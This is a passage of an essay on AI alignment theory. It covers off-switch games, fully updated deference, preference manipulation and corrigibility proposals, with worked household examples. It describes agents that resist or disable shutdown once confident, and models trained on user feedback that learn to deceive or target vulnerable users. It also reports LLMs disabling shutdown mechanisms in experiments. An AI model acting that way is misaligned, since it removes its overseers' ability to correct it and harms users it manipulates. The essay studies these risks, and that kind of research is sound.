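where α, the learning rate, is 0.1. The concept "she gets what she wants" has a fixed weight of 1, and "books on the shelf" starts with a weight of 0. For twenty evenings she wants the books shelved. The agent shelves them and receives a reward of 1 when she is satisfied, which ends the evening, so the value of the next thought is 0.

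If the agent thinks about her every time, it correctly predicts a reward of 1, so the shelf gains no value of its own. But suppose tidying becomes a routine that the agent carries out without thinking about her. The thought then contains only the shelf, whose weight w rises by 0.1 × (1 − w) each evening. After twenty evenings, w is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.

She then starts studying for an exam and wants her books on the table. The agent notices, thinks about her again, and is 80% sure of the change. Leaving the books out scores 0.8. Shelving them scores 1.08, which is 0.2 for the chance that she still wants them shelved plus 0.88 for the shelf itself, so the agent shelves them. An assistant in the game with the same belief would compare 0.8 with 0.2 and leave them out. The wired agent would leave them out only if it were at least 94% sure.

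If the agent keeps learning, it corrects the error. Each time it shelves the books and disappoints her, the reward is 0 and the shelf's weight falls, first to 0.77, then to 0.67 and 0.59. After three mistakes it leaves the books out, even if it is still only 80% sure. Continued updating, which Byrnes warns about in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, helps here. But three mistakes would be too many if the action were burning her letters. And if programmers had stopped all learning of values before her exam, the agent's attachment to shelves would be permanent.

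The closest evidence is about people, and it is mixed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often keep a goal and switch to other means when circumstances change, as the assistant would. They also review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak, and that past investment keeps people in failing projects. These studies concern people pursuing their own goals, and a learner rewarded for serving someone else's goals might become more or less attached to particular habits than people do.

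### Preferences that the agent can change

In the original game, and in the version Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use, θ is drawn once at the start and then stays fixed, so the assistant cannot change what the human wants. But people's tastes change, and an assistant that lives with someone for years may be one of the causes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a model in which θ can move. They call it a dynamic reward Markov decision process, and its transition rule is

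T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a turns the current state s and parameter θ into s′ and θ′. θ covers anything that affects how the person judges what happens, including her beliefs and emotions, so the action can change her as well as the room.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates being shown more at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his earlier views. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives each day would lose 100 on the first day and gain 100 on each later day by showing him the theories, so it does best to convert him if it plans at least three days ahead. Bob would object to this before his conversion and approve of it afterward, and no policy is best by both standards.

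The same could happen in the living room. Suppose the agent can satisfy a woman's complicated taste on 60% of evenings. It could instead spend ten evenings talking her into liking bare tables, satisfy her on none of those evenings, and then satisfy her on every evening afterwards. Over n evenings, serving her existing taste gives 0.6n satisfied evenings and changing it gives n − 10, which is more once n exceeds 25. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average rating would be higher after the change, a system that maximises her ratings as she gives them will change her, provided it plans far enough ahead.

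A shorter planning horizon does not always help. Clickbait raises a user's ratings immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that ignores later effects has the strongest incentive to recommend it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A changeable θ also weakens the argument from the off-switch game. Asking about the letters is worth 6 because the person refuses in the 40% of cases where she wants to keep them. If the assistant could first persuade her that the letters were clutter, and counted her new opinion as correct, asking would be worth 10. It would still leave the off switch alone and obey her answer, but it would already have ensured that she would agree.

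It is therefore necessary to decide whose judgement counts when a person changes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Preferences used to judge the result | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she ends up with | Her earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Those she starts with | The system may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
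| Those she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their natural development alone | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Those she has now, with no planning ahead | Clickbait is still attractive, and the system is less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
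| All of them, none of which may judge her worse off than without the system | Again, doing nothing may be the only choice |

An assistant that treated θ as permanent would come closest to serving the human's original preferences. Carroll and colleagues show how this can fail with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but if he became one, he would hate it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Learning more about Derek would not help, because the analysis already assumes the system knows all his possible preferences and how they change.

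The wired agent's behavior depends on what its concept refers to when it thinks about the future. If a plan scores well because the supervisor ends up getting whatever she then wants, the agent has a reason to change what she wants. But the agent would judge any such plan by its current values, which is why Byrnes, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, does not expect it to deceive itself. If it currently values the supervisor's present wishes, a plan to talk her out of them should score badly, because she would object. That would protect her from manipulation, but the agent might keep acting on wishes she no longer has. Labelled clips could determine which meaning the agent learned only if some showed people changing their minds, and raters would then have to decide which changes were legitimate.

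Forbidding all influence would rule out too much, since people go to teachers and therapists to change. Even asking a question can influence someone. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people's preferences depended on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People were also more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survived instead of how many died. In the off-switch game, the person's answer reveals what she already wanted, but a real question about the letters might help create the preference. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to regulate how a system changes people's preferences over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. This proposal has a similar problem, because a system that influences what people want can also influence what they endorse.

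### Flattery and manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The reward was the users' feedback, so the result applies most directly to a brain-like agent that has learned to value approval instead of what its supervisor wants.

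In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects an agent that wants immediate approval to flatter people and one that wants their eventual approval to brainwash them. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the first agent serves the preferences a person has now and the second serves the ones she ends up with. Byrnes adds that an agent that took pride in being helpful, in the usual sense, could still be a flatterer. People generally don't find it kind or helpful when someone keeps pressing a point after they have suggested agreeing to disagree.

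He tests this argument in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist says that a flatterer can still be useful if people can check its work. The pessimist replies that no checkable task would be enough to protect the world from a dangerous AGI built by someone else. That reply depends on Byrnes's scenario, in which many groups could soon build such an AGI. It is a weak objection in the living room, where the woman can see whether her books are on the shelf. She would find it harder, though, to check whether the agent had recycled a letter she wanted to keep.

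The optimist also suggests having agents debate each other in front of a human judge. Byrnes usually expects ruthless agents to subvert such a debate and escape, but agents that only wanted to please might not. The pessimist answers that the debate would still fail, because an agent that wants the judge to feel understood and helped is not trying to win.

They also disagree about whether a drive for approval has to end in manipulation. The pessimist thinks people are honest largely because they might get caught. A far more capable agent could be sure of never getting caught, and if it wanted admiration, it could manipulate people into adoring it. The optimist replies that the pride people develop from wanting approval does not need a real audience. For example, some people try to live up to a cartoon character, whom they cannot manipulate because the character isn't real.

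Byrnes supports the optimist with his own experience. He worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who would not mind, but it hardly bothers him to annoy people by openly disagreeing when he is confident he is right. He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. One person's introspection is weak evidence for this, especially since he has never had that kind of power over anyone. The pessimist also suspects that pride needs occasional contact with people who could catch a lie, and Byrnes does not resolve this.

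Christiano's proposal for "act-based" agents is meant to avoid both flattery and manipulation. At each step, the agent does what its supervisor would want it to do. As Byrnes explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), it would not lie to her, because she would not want it to. It would also gain nothing by changing her later opinions, since only her view of the present act would count. Arbital's *Act based agents* adds that the agent's model of people can contain some errors, because even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. A vague understanding would help less with smaller questions, such as whether the woman would approve of the agent quietly dropping the subject of her letters.

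Byrnes warns that the idea "sounds much simpler than it is". If programmers reward the agent whenever a particular person approves of its actions, they again reward lies that nobody notices, so Byrnes expects the agent to learn to make a good impression instead of being honest.

He currently prefers a different goal. The agent would dislike being confused, enjoy working things out, and take pride in telling people what it had found, even if they did not want to hear it. He considers this safer than aiming for a helpful assistant, but admits that such an agent could probably convince people of anything, so an error in its motives would be just as serious. Its role would also differ from that of the assistant in the game. If it worked as intended, it would tell the woman what was in the letters and what she might lose by recycling them, and leave the decision to her.

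## Does deference survive once the agent's estimates converge?

In the off-switch game, the assistant waits for the person's answer because it may learn from it. After years with the same person, it could predict most of her answers. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an assistant that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can, and may have a reason to resist shutdown well before then. The article presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

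### The option of learning first

Arbital's example is a machine that considers three utility functions equally likely, where no single outcome is good by all three. Suppose they are three ways the woman might want her whole flat arranged. The assistant starts on the first arrangement, and she reaches for the off switch. It concludes that the first was wrong and gives each of the other two a probability of one half. It can now guess between them, compromise, or shut down and let her arrange the flat herself. Shutting down is better than compromising if

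½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

where c is the best compromise, and v₂ and v₃ are what she would achieve if she wanted the second or the third arrangement. Say that the compromise scores 50 out of 100 by either standard. She works more slowly than the assistant but knows what she wants, so she would score 70. The assistant should let her switch it off.

But it can also stop the switch from working, watch her until it knows which arrangement she wants, and then carry that out. If it would score 95 once it knew, this is better than shutting down. An assistant that expects to know her taste by Friday has a reason to avoid shutdown on Monday, before it has learned anything, because shutdown would keep it from using that knowledge. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would resist shutdown about as much as if its programmers had given it, from the start, whatever goal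 it will eventually settle on.

Programmers would also remove the assistant's reason to defer if they made it believe that it could never find out what the human wants. The assistant lets her take over only because it thinks her actions depend on her wishes, and if they do, it can learn her wishes by watching her. If it really could learn nothing more, it would pursue its average estimate of her wishes as a fixed goal.

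The same difficulty applies to the assistant's learning rule. If programmers notice that the rule leads to the wrong goal and try to replace it, the assistant has a reason to stop them, because a new rule would lead away from the goal it expects to reach. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a short forum exchange, connects this to the problem of pointers. The rule has to find the human in the assistant's world model and extract her utility function, so the assistant would also defend any mistake about what counts as a human.

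The argument depends on an assumption that the original off-switch game excludes. If the woman knew the assistant would score 95 and she would score 70, she would leave it on. So the assistant gains by disabling the switch only if she might press it when she shouldn't, or if the assistant is wrong about what she wants.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

The letters example shows when deference ends. Recycling the letters is worth +10 if they are clutter, which has probability p, and −10 if she wants them. She gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the letters are worth. The expected payoffs are

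act: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

wait: 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε)

The gain from waiting is the difference, 10(1 − ε − p). Waiting therefore beats acting only while p is below 1 − ε. If she is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.9:

| p | Act | Wait | Probability that the letters are clutter if she says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 92% |

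The last column follows from Bayes' rule and explains the threshold. At p = 0.6, a "no" would change the assistant's mind. At p = 0.99, the assistant would still be 92% sure that the letters were clutter and that she had made a mistake. A second independent "no" would lower this to 55% and a third to 12%, so a persistent person could still change its mind. But if the assistant attributes all three to one bad mood, the second and third won't lower its confidence any further.

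If the human never made mistakes, the assistant would have some reason to wait at any p below 1, though at 0.99 the gain from waiting would be only 0.1. If she makes mistakes at any rate above zero, the assistant stops deferring before it is certain. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove the limiting case, that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes.

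The assistant can reach the threshold quickly. Suppose it starts at p = 0.6 and asks, and she approves. Her approval multiplies the odds by nine, which raises p to 0.93. If a similar stack of letters arrives the next week and the assistant assumes the same answer applies, it will recycle them without asking.

If recycling letters she wanted counted as a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the assistant would keep deferring until p reached about 0.999. An assistant that takes irreversible harm seriously would thus defer for much longer than the first calculation suggests. But the figure of 1,000 comes from the assistant's own estimate of what she values, so the extra deference protects her only if that estimate is roughly right.

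In the game, the designer supplies the human's error rate, ε, as part of the human model. A brain-like agent would have to learn this rate itself, as people learn whose advice to trust. If it came to believe that the human errs 30% of the time, it would stop deferring at p = 0.7.

### Converging on the right reward or the wrong one

Whether overriding her does any harm depends on what the assistant has converged on. Take p = 0.99 and an error rate of 10% again:

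| | Act | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is right, and 99% of such letters are clutter | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| The assistant is wrong, and she wants all of them | −10 | −1 |

If the assistant is right, overriding her gains 0.9 on average, because she sometimes keeps letters she has no use for. If it is wrong, overriding her loses 9. If the chance of this kind of error is more than one in eleven, a designer should therefore prefer an assistant that waits. The assistant will not reach this conclusion itself, because its 0.99 already includes every doubt its model allows.

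The second case gets worse if the agent also learns her error rate. Suppose it begins with a rough estimate, equivalent to having seen her make one mistake in ten decisions. It is wrongly convinced that she doesn't want her letters, and she objects to ten of its next twenty plans. If it counts all ten objections as mistakes and all ten approvals as correct, its estimate of her error rate rises to 11 in 30, or 37%, and its threshold for deferring falls from 0.9 to 0.63. Her objections therefore make it trust her less, even on matters about which it is much less sure.

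### Obedience in a learning robot

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how a robot's obedience changes as it learns. In each round of the simulations, a noisily rational human orders one of ten actions, and the robot either carries it out or takes a different one. Each action has ten features, such as how much it tidies the room or how long it takes, and θ is the set of weights the human gives these features. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best by its estimate.

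As the robot learned, it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best. Milli and colleagues prove that this happens to any robot of this kind whose estimate converges on the true θ. Its reward rises as its obedience falls. With a less rational human, the robot eventually gains more from disobeying, but that gain takes longer to reach because the human's orders reveal less about θ. A robot that uses the average of its belief about θ does at least as well in every round as one that obeys blindly, and blind obedience is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

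A simple way to estimate θ is to choose the value that makes the human's orders most probable, regardless of any prior. A robot that does this will obey the human's first order if some estimate of θ would lead it to obey, provided that its estimates are allowed to be large enough. A wrong belief about how noisy the human is does not change its actions, because the error only scales the estimate. The theoretically optimal robot has neither property.

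This seems to conflict with the result about certainty, since a robot with a single best estimate has no uncertainty, but the two papers measure different things. In the 2017 paper, the robot always hears the order before it chooses, and obedience means following it. In the 2025 paper by Benavoli and colleagues, the robot chooses whether to hand over the decision at all. In 1,000 simulations, a robot with a single best estimate never left the decision to the human, while three others that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. A robot could therefore follow early orders and still have no reason to keep its off switch working.

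#### A test for a wrong model

The results change when the robot's list of features is wrong. Suppose the woman cares about who wrote each letter, and the robot has no feature for that. Some of her orders will look like noise, so the robot will disobey more often than it would with the right model, and it may do worse than if it had obeyed blindly. If the robot instead has extra features that she doesn't care about, it obeys more often than it needs to but still reaches the full advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

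The trial period that Carey criticised comes from the same paper. For each order in that period, the robot estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have carried out the order given that estimate. With the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it is often no, some orders make no sense for any θ the robot can represent, and the robot obeys permanently. A trial of ten orders improved the performance of robots with missing features and made no difference to robots with no missing features.

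The test detects models that are too simple to explain what people ask for. It is unlikely to catch a faulty model that has very many features, because almost any order will look best under some θ, even if the feature that matters is missing. A brain-like agent would have very many learned concepts, so it would probably pass even when its explanation of an order was wrong.

### Would a broad enough prior solve the problem?

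Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Alexander illustrates MIRI's argument with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them what their favourite colour is and carries on. Its goal depends on one of their preferences, but this gives it no reason to stop.

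Russell answered that a machine can become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. An assistant should begin with a weak prior, spread over a great many possible utility functions, and converge gradually. Until it converges, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe. He argued that even if the prior left out the true utility function, it might include one that was 0.1% different. People would then get at least 99.9% of the possible utility, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

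That last step measures the difference by its results. A utility function can be almost identical to the true one and still lead to very different results when a capable machine maximises it. For example, a function that is right about 999 things the woman cares about, but gives her letters no value, would lead the assistant to burn them to save a few minutes of dusting. Russell's reassurance holds if the prior includes a function that leads to good outcomes, which is harder to ensure than including one that is right about nearly everything.

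Russell also doubted that the option of learning first creates a special problem, because staying on to observe is itself an action and the off-switch game applies to it. If the assistant is certain that staying on is harmless, there is no problem. If staying on might do harm, for instance because it is blocking a railway line, the assistant has the usual reason to ask. This argument holds as long as the assistant judges harm correctly, but the machine with the paperclips wrongly judges that staying on is harmless.

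Yudkowsky replied that a machine can stop learning and act before it is certain. It does so when it expects to gain less from further evidence than it would lose by gathering it, and it can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He thinks that by then, every learning rule anyone can currently state would have settled on something far from human values. If someone did find a perfect rule, the machine would be safe to leave running, but it still wouldn't accept shutdown, so nobody could add a line of code that the programmers had left out.

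Russell and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing about the value of having a machine learn human preferences. Russell compared this approach to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denied that this helps with shutdown. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky is right if the machine can end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and cannot be corrected, and that Russell is right otherwise.

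One can go further than Russell and argue that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. If the prior includes the woman's true preferences and the assistant updates correctly, then an assistant that refuses to shut down because it can do better is probably right by her own standards. Any failure must come from a bad prior or faulty updating. Developers may also have a commercial reason to favour machines that act effectively over those with accurate beliefs, but almost any design would have this problem.

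This explains well where the danger comes from but doesn't reduce it, because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the prior or the updating is wrong, as Carey's counterexamples showed. Before its estimates converge, an assistant with a reasonably broad prior would still ask many useful questions and avoid many mistakes. The reply therefore supports using reward uncertainty to make an assistant careful while it learns, but gives much less support to using it as a safeguard against a flawed design.

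### Does an agent that forms new concepts ever converge?

The assistant in the game can converge because its list of possible rewards never changes, but a brain-like agent has no fixed list. Suppose it is 99% sure that the old letters are clutter, and then learns about keepsakes, which people value but never use. It now thinks the letters have a 20% chance of being keepsakes, so p falls to 0.8. With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 7 and acting is worth 6, so the agent has a reason to ask again.

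New concepts could also reduce deference. The agent might discover that the woman refuses almost everything when she has slept badly. On those mornings it would use a much higher ε, and might override her at a level of confidence at which it would normally wait. This would often be sensible, but the agent could also attribute any objection she makes in the morning to bad sleep, even when the objection is sound.

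An agent that can invent hypotheses has one advantage over an assistant with a fixed list of them. If the agent is sure that the human wants something and believes that she errs 10% of the time, then it should put the chance of her refusing it ten times in a row at one in ten billion. When she does, a fixed list might contain no better explanation than ten errors. A brain-like agent could suspect that its model was missing something and look for an explanation that fits both her earlier behaviour and her refusals.

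When the human's behaviour surprises it, the agent might decide that it had misunderstood what she wants, or that something, such as a persuasive friend, was impairing her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that her behaviour alone cannot settle which explanation is right. The agent's choice would depend on how readily it attributes surprising behaviour to failings in people, and forming new concepts does not make that tendency correct.

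Even if a new concept makes the agent doubt what the human wants, that doubt supports deference only if it affects the agent's motives. Suppose the agent is considering a plan to recycle her letters. If the programmers froze a thought assessor before the agent learned about keepsakes, the assessor may keep scoring the plan by how well it fits "clutter". The agent could then understand that she might treasure the letters and still be motivated to recycle them.

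An agent that never fully converges could also resist shutdown. It may not know which concepts it will have next year, but it can expect to understand the human better by then. If it is attracted to her getting what she wants, and expects to serve her better than she could serve herself, it already has a reason to stay on. New concepts could therefore make the agent ask about letters again without making it any more willing to let her switch it off.

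### Wanting to be corrected

Programmers could instead try to give the agent a direct preference for accepting correction, so that it would defer even when it was sure. Suppose it dislikes overriding her as much as losing c points. In the letters example, the gain from waiting becomes 10(1 − ε − p) + c. With an error rate of 10%, any c above 1 would make the agent wait even if it were certain that the letters were clutter. If the stakes were ±10,000 instead of ±10, c would have to exceed 1,000. A preference strong enough for household decisions could therefore be too weak for high-stakes ones, where people would most want the agent to defer.

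Max Harms, an alignment researcher, proposes removing whatever would compete with this preference. In his plan, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), the agent's only goal is to empower the person it serves, without manipulating her. According to the notes to Robert Wiblin's October 2025 interview with Harms, earlier approaches mostly treated corrigibility as a limit on some other goal, such as making the world good, which gave the AI a reason to resist shutdown. Essentially no empirical work had tested the idea, according to the same notes, and there were no benchmarks or training runs.

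Harms, like Christiano, expects an agent that starts out roughly corrigible to help people correct it, so programmers would not have to get corrigibility exactly right. Christiano also expects such an agent to build successors that are easier to correct. He compares the acceptable starting points to a basin of attraction, a region where every starting point leads towards the same end state. Byrnes's doubts about agents whose concepts have drifted and Yudkowsky's doubts about agents that care about outcomes also apply here.

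Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that the process depends on people noticing problems. He compares it to designing a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the designers can test it only on a lake. They quickly fix the leaks they can see. After that, tests on the lake reveal nothing more, and the ship's safety depends on how well they understand the differences between the lake and the ocean. The storm stands for the situation in a laboratory after an AI has helped with ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about its motives.

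Some of Gillen's examples of hidden flaws come from human psychology. A person may behave well by seeking the approval of an imagined mentor. If she consults the mentor only when she thinks he knows more than she does, she will stop consulting him once she has learned enough. An agent could acquire a preference for correction with the same condition. During testing, its programmers would see it accept every correction, because they would still know more than it did. Its deference would later end for the same reason as in the assistance game, even though nobody had based it on reward uncertainty.

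Christiano's argument is strongest for flaws that the agent knows about, since an agent that wants to be corrected would report them. Gillen replies that the agent, like its programmers, would mostly have to guess how it will change. He also warns that training against each visible fault may hide the cause without removing it, and that a very capable agent could pass a corrigibility test that it recognised as a test. He agrees that better tools for reading the agent's thoughts would improve the odds somewhat, but thinks this route to AGI is nearly certain to fail.

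That confidence comes from imagining possible flaws and estimating how many would escape detection. Gillen admits this method could exaggerate the risk, because someone who looks hard for flaws will find some very unlikely ones. His argument is a good reason not to count on the basin, but it can't establish how large the basin is.

Yudkowsky's original idea of corrigibility, as Gillen describes it, relies on the agent somehow understanding that it may be flawed, rather than on a basin. This understanding would have to survive everything the agent learned later. The designers would have to get this one property right at the first attempt, and could then correct the rest. Arbital explains why this is hard to formalise. An agent that sees people moving towards the switch updates on that evidence and then normally trusts its updated beliefs. It would need to believe that its reasoning about its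 goal will still be wrong after every update, including the update on this very belief, so that shutting down is the best choice left. The nearest comparison Arbital offers is Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some decision theories can represent that situation, but Arbital does not claim that any of them yields an agent that accepts shutdown.

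### Incomplete preferences and a separate rule for shutdown

Some apparent human error may come from forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare. The woman may value both a tidy flat and her memories, with no fixed way to trade one off against the other. If the assistant makes her choose, she may keep one letter and throw away another just like it. Benavoli and colleagues show that a perfectly rational person forced to make such choices will look error-prone to a robot that assumes she has a single utility function. If she can't compare the options for half of her letters and picks at random, the robot will count about a quarter of her decisions as mistakes, and it will stop deferring at p = 0.75.

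They recommend letting people say that they cannot choose. The robot then learns several utility functions for one person, and ranks one option above another only if all of those functions do. No option is then better than deferring to a rational person, even for a robot with no uncertainty. But if the person makes mistakes and the robot is certain of her preferences, some other option is again always better than deferring. Allowing incomplete preferences therefore keeps the robot from underestimating her, but the robot still needs uncertainty to have a reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes.

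Benavoli and colleagues propose a shutdown method that does work without uncertainty. They first consider a fixed bonus for obeying the shutdown instruction. The bonus must be larger than anything the robot could gain from its tasks, so it has to grow with the number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would make the robot unable to tell a good task from a bad one. They replace the bonus with a lexicographic utility, under which the robot first compares two plans by whether they comply with the instruction, and compares how well they do the task only if they tie. When the person says "shut down", every plan that complies is better than every plan that doesn't, however valuable the task is. When she says "stay on", the order reverses, so the robot has no reason to cause its own shutdown either.

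Telling a system that shutdown comes first is not enough to produce this ordering. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's messages.

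A strict ordering also has trouble with small risks. In the paper's example, a robot's first rule is never to kill anyone. Since every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident, the robot might refuse to drive out for coffee. A shutdown rule could similarly forbid any plan with the slightest chance of interfering with the switch. Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown more tractable than most moral rules, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for what happens afterwards. They leave open how to build such a utility into a real system. They also don't model an agent that plans over time, which might accept a loss now to manipulate the switch later.

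In a brain-like agent, the reward module could contain the rule, since programmers write that part. The module could detect a button press or a fixed code word without any information about the woman's wishes. It could then veto every thought except those about shutting down, however sure the agent was that she was making a mistake. Before she pressed the button, though, the module would also have to veto the agent's plans to hide it, break it or talk her out of using it. To recognise those plans, it would need a thought assessor for "this would stop her from switching me off", and the programmers would have to connect that assessor to the right learned concept.
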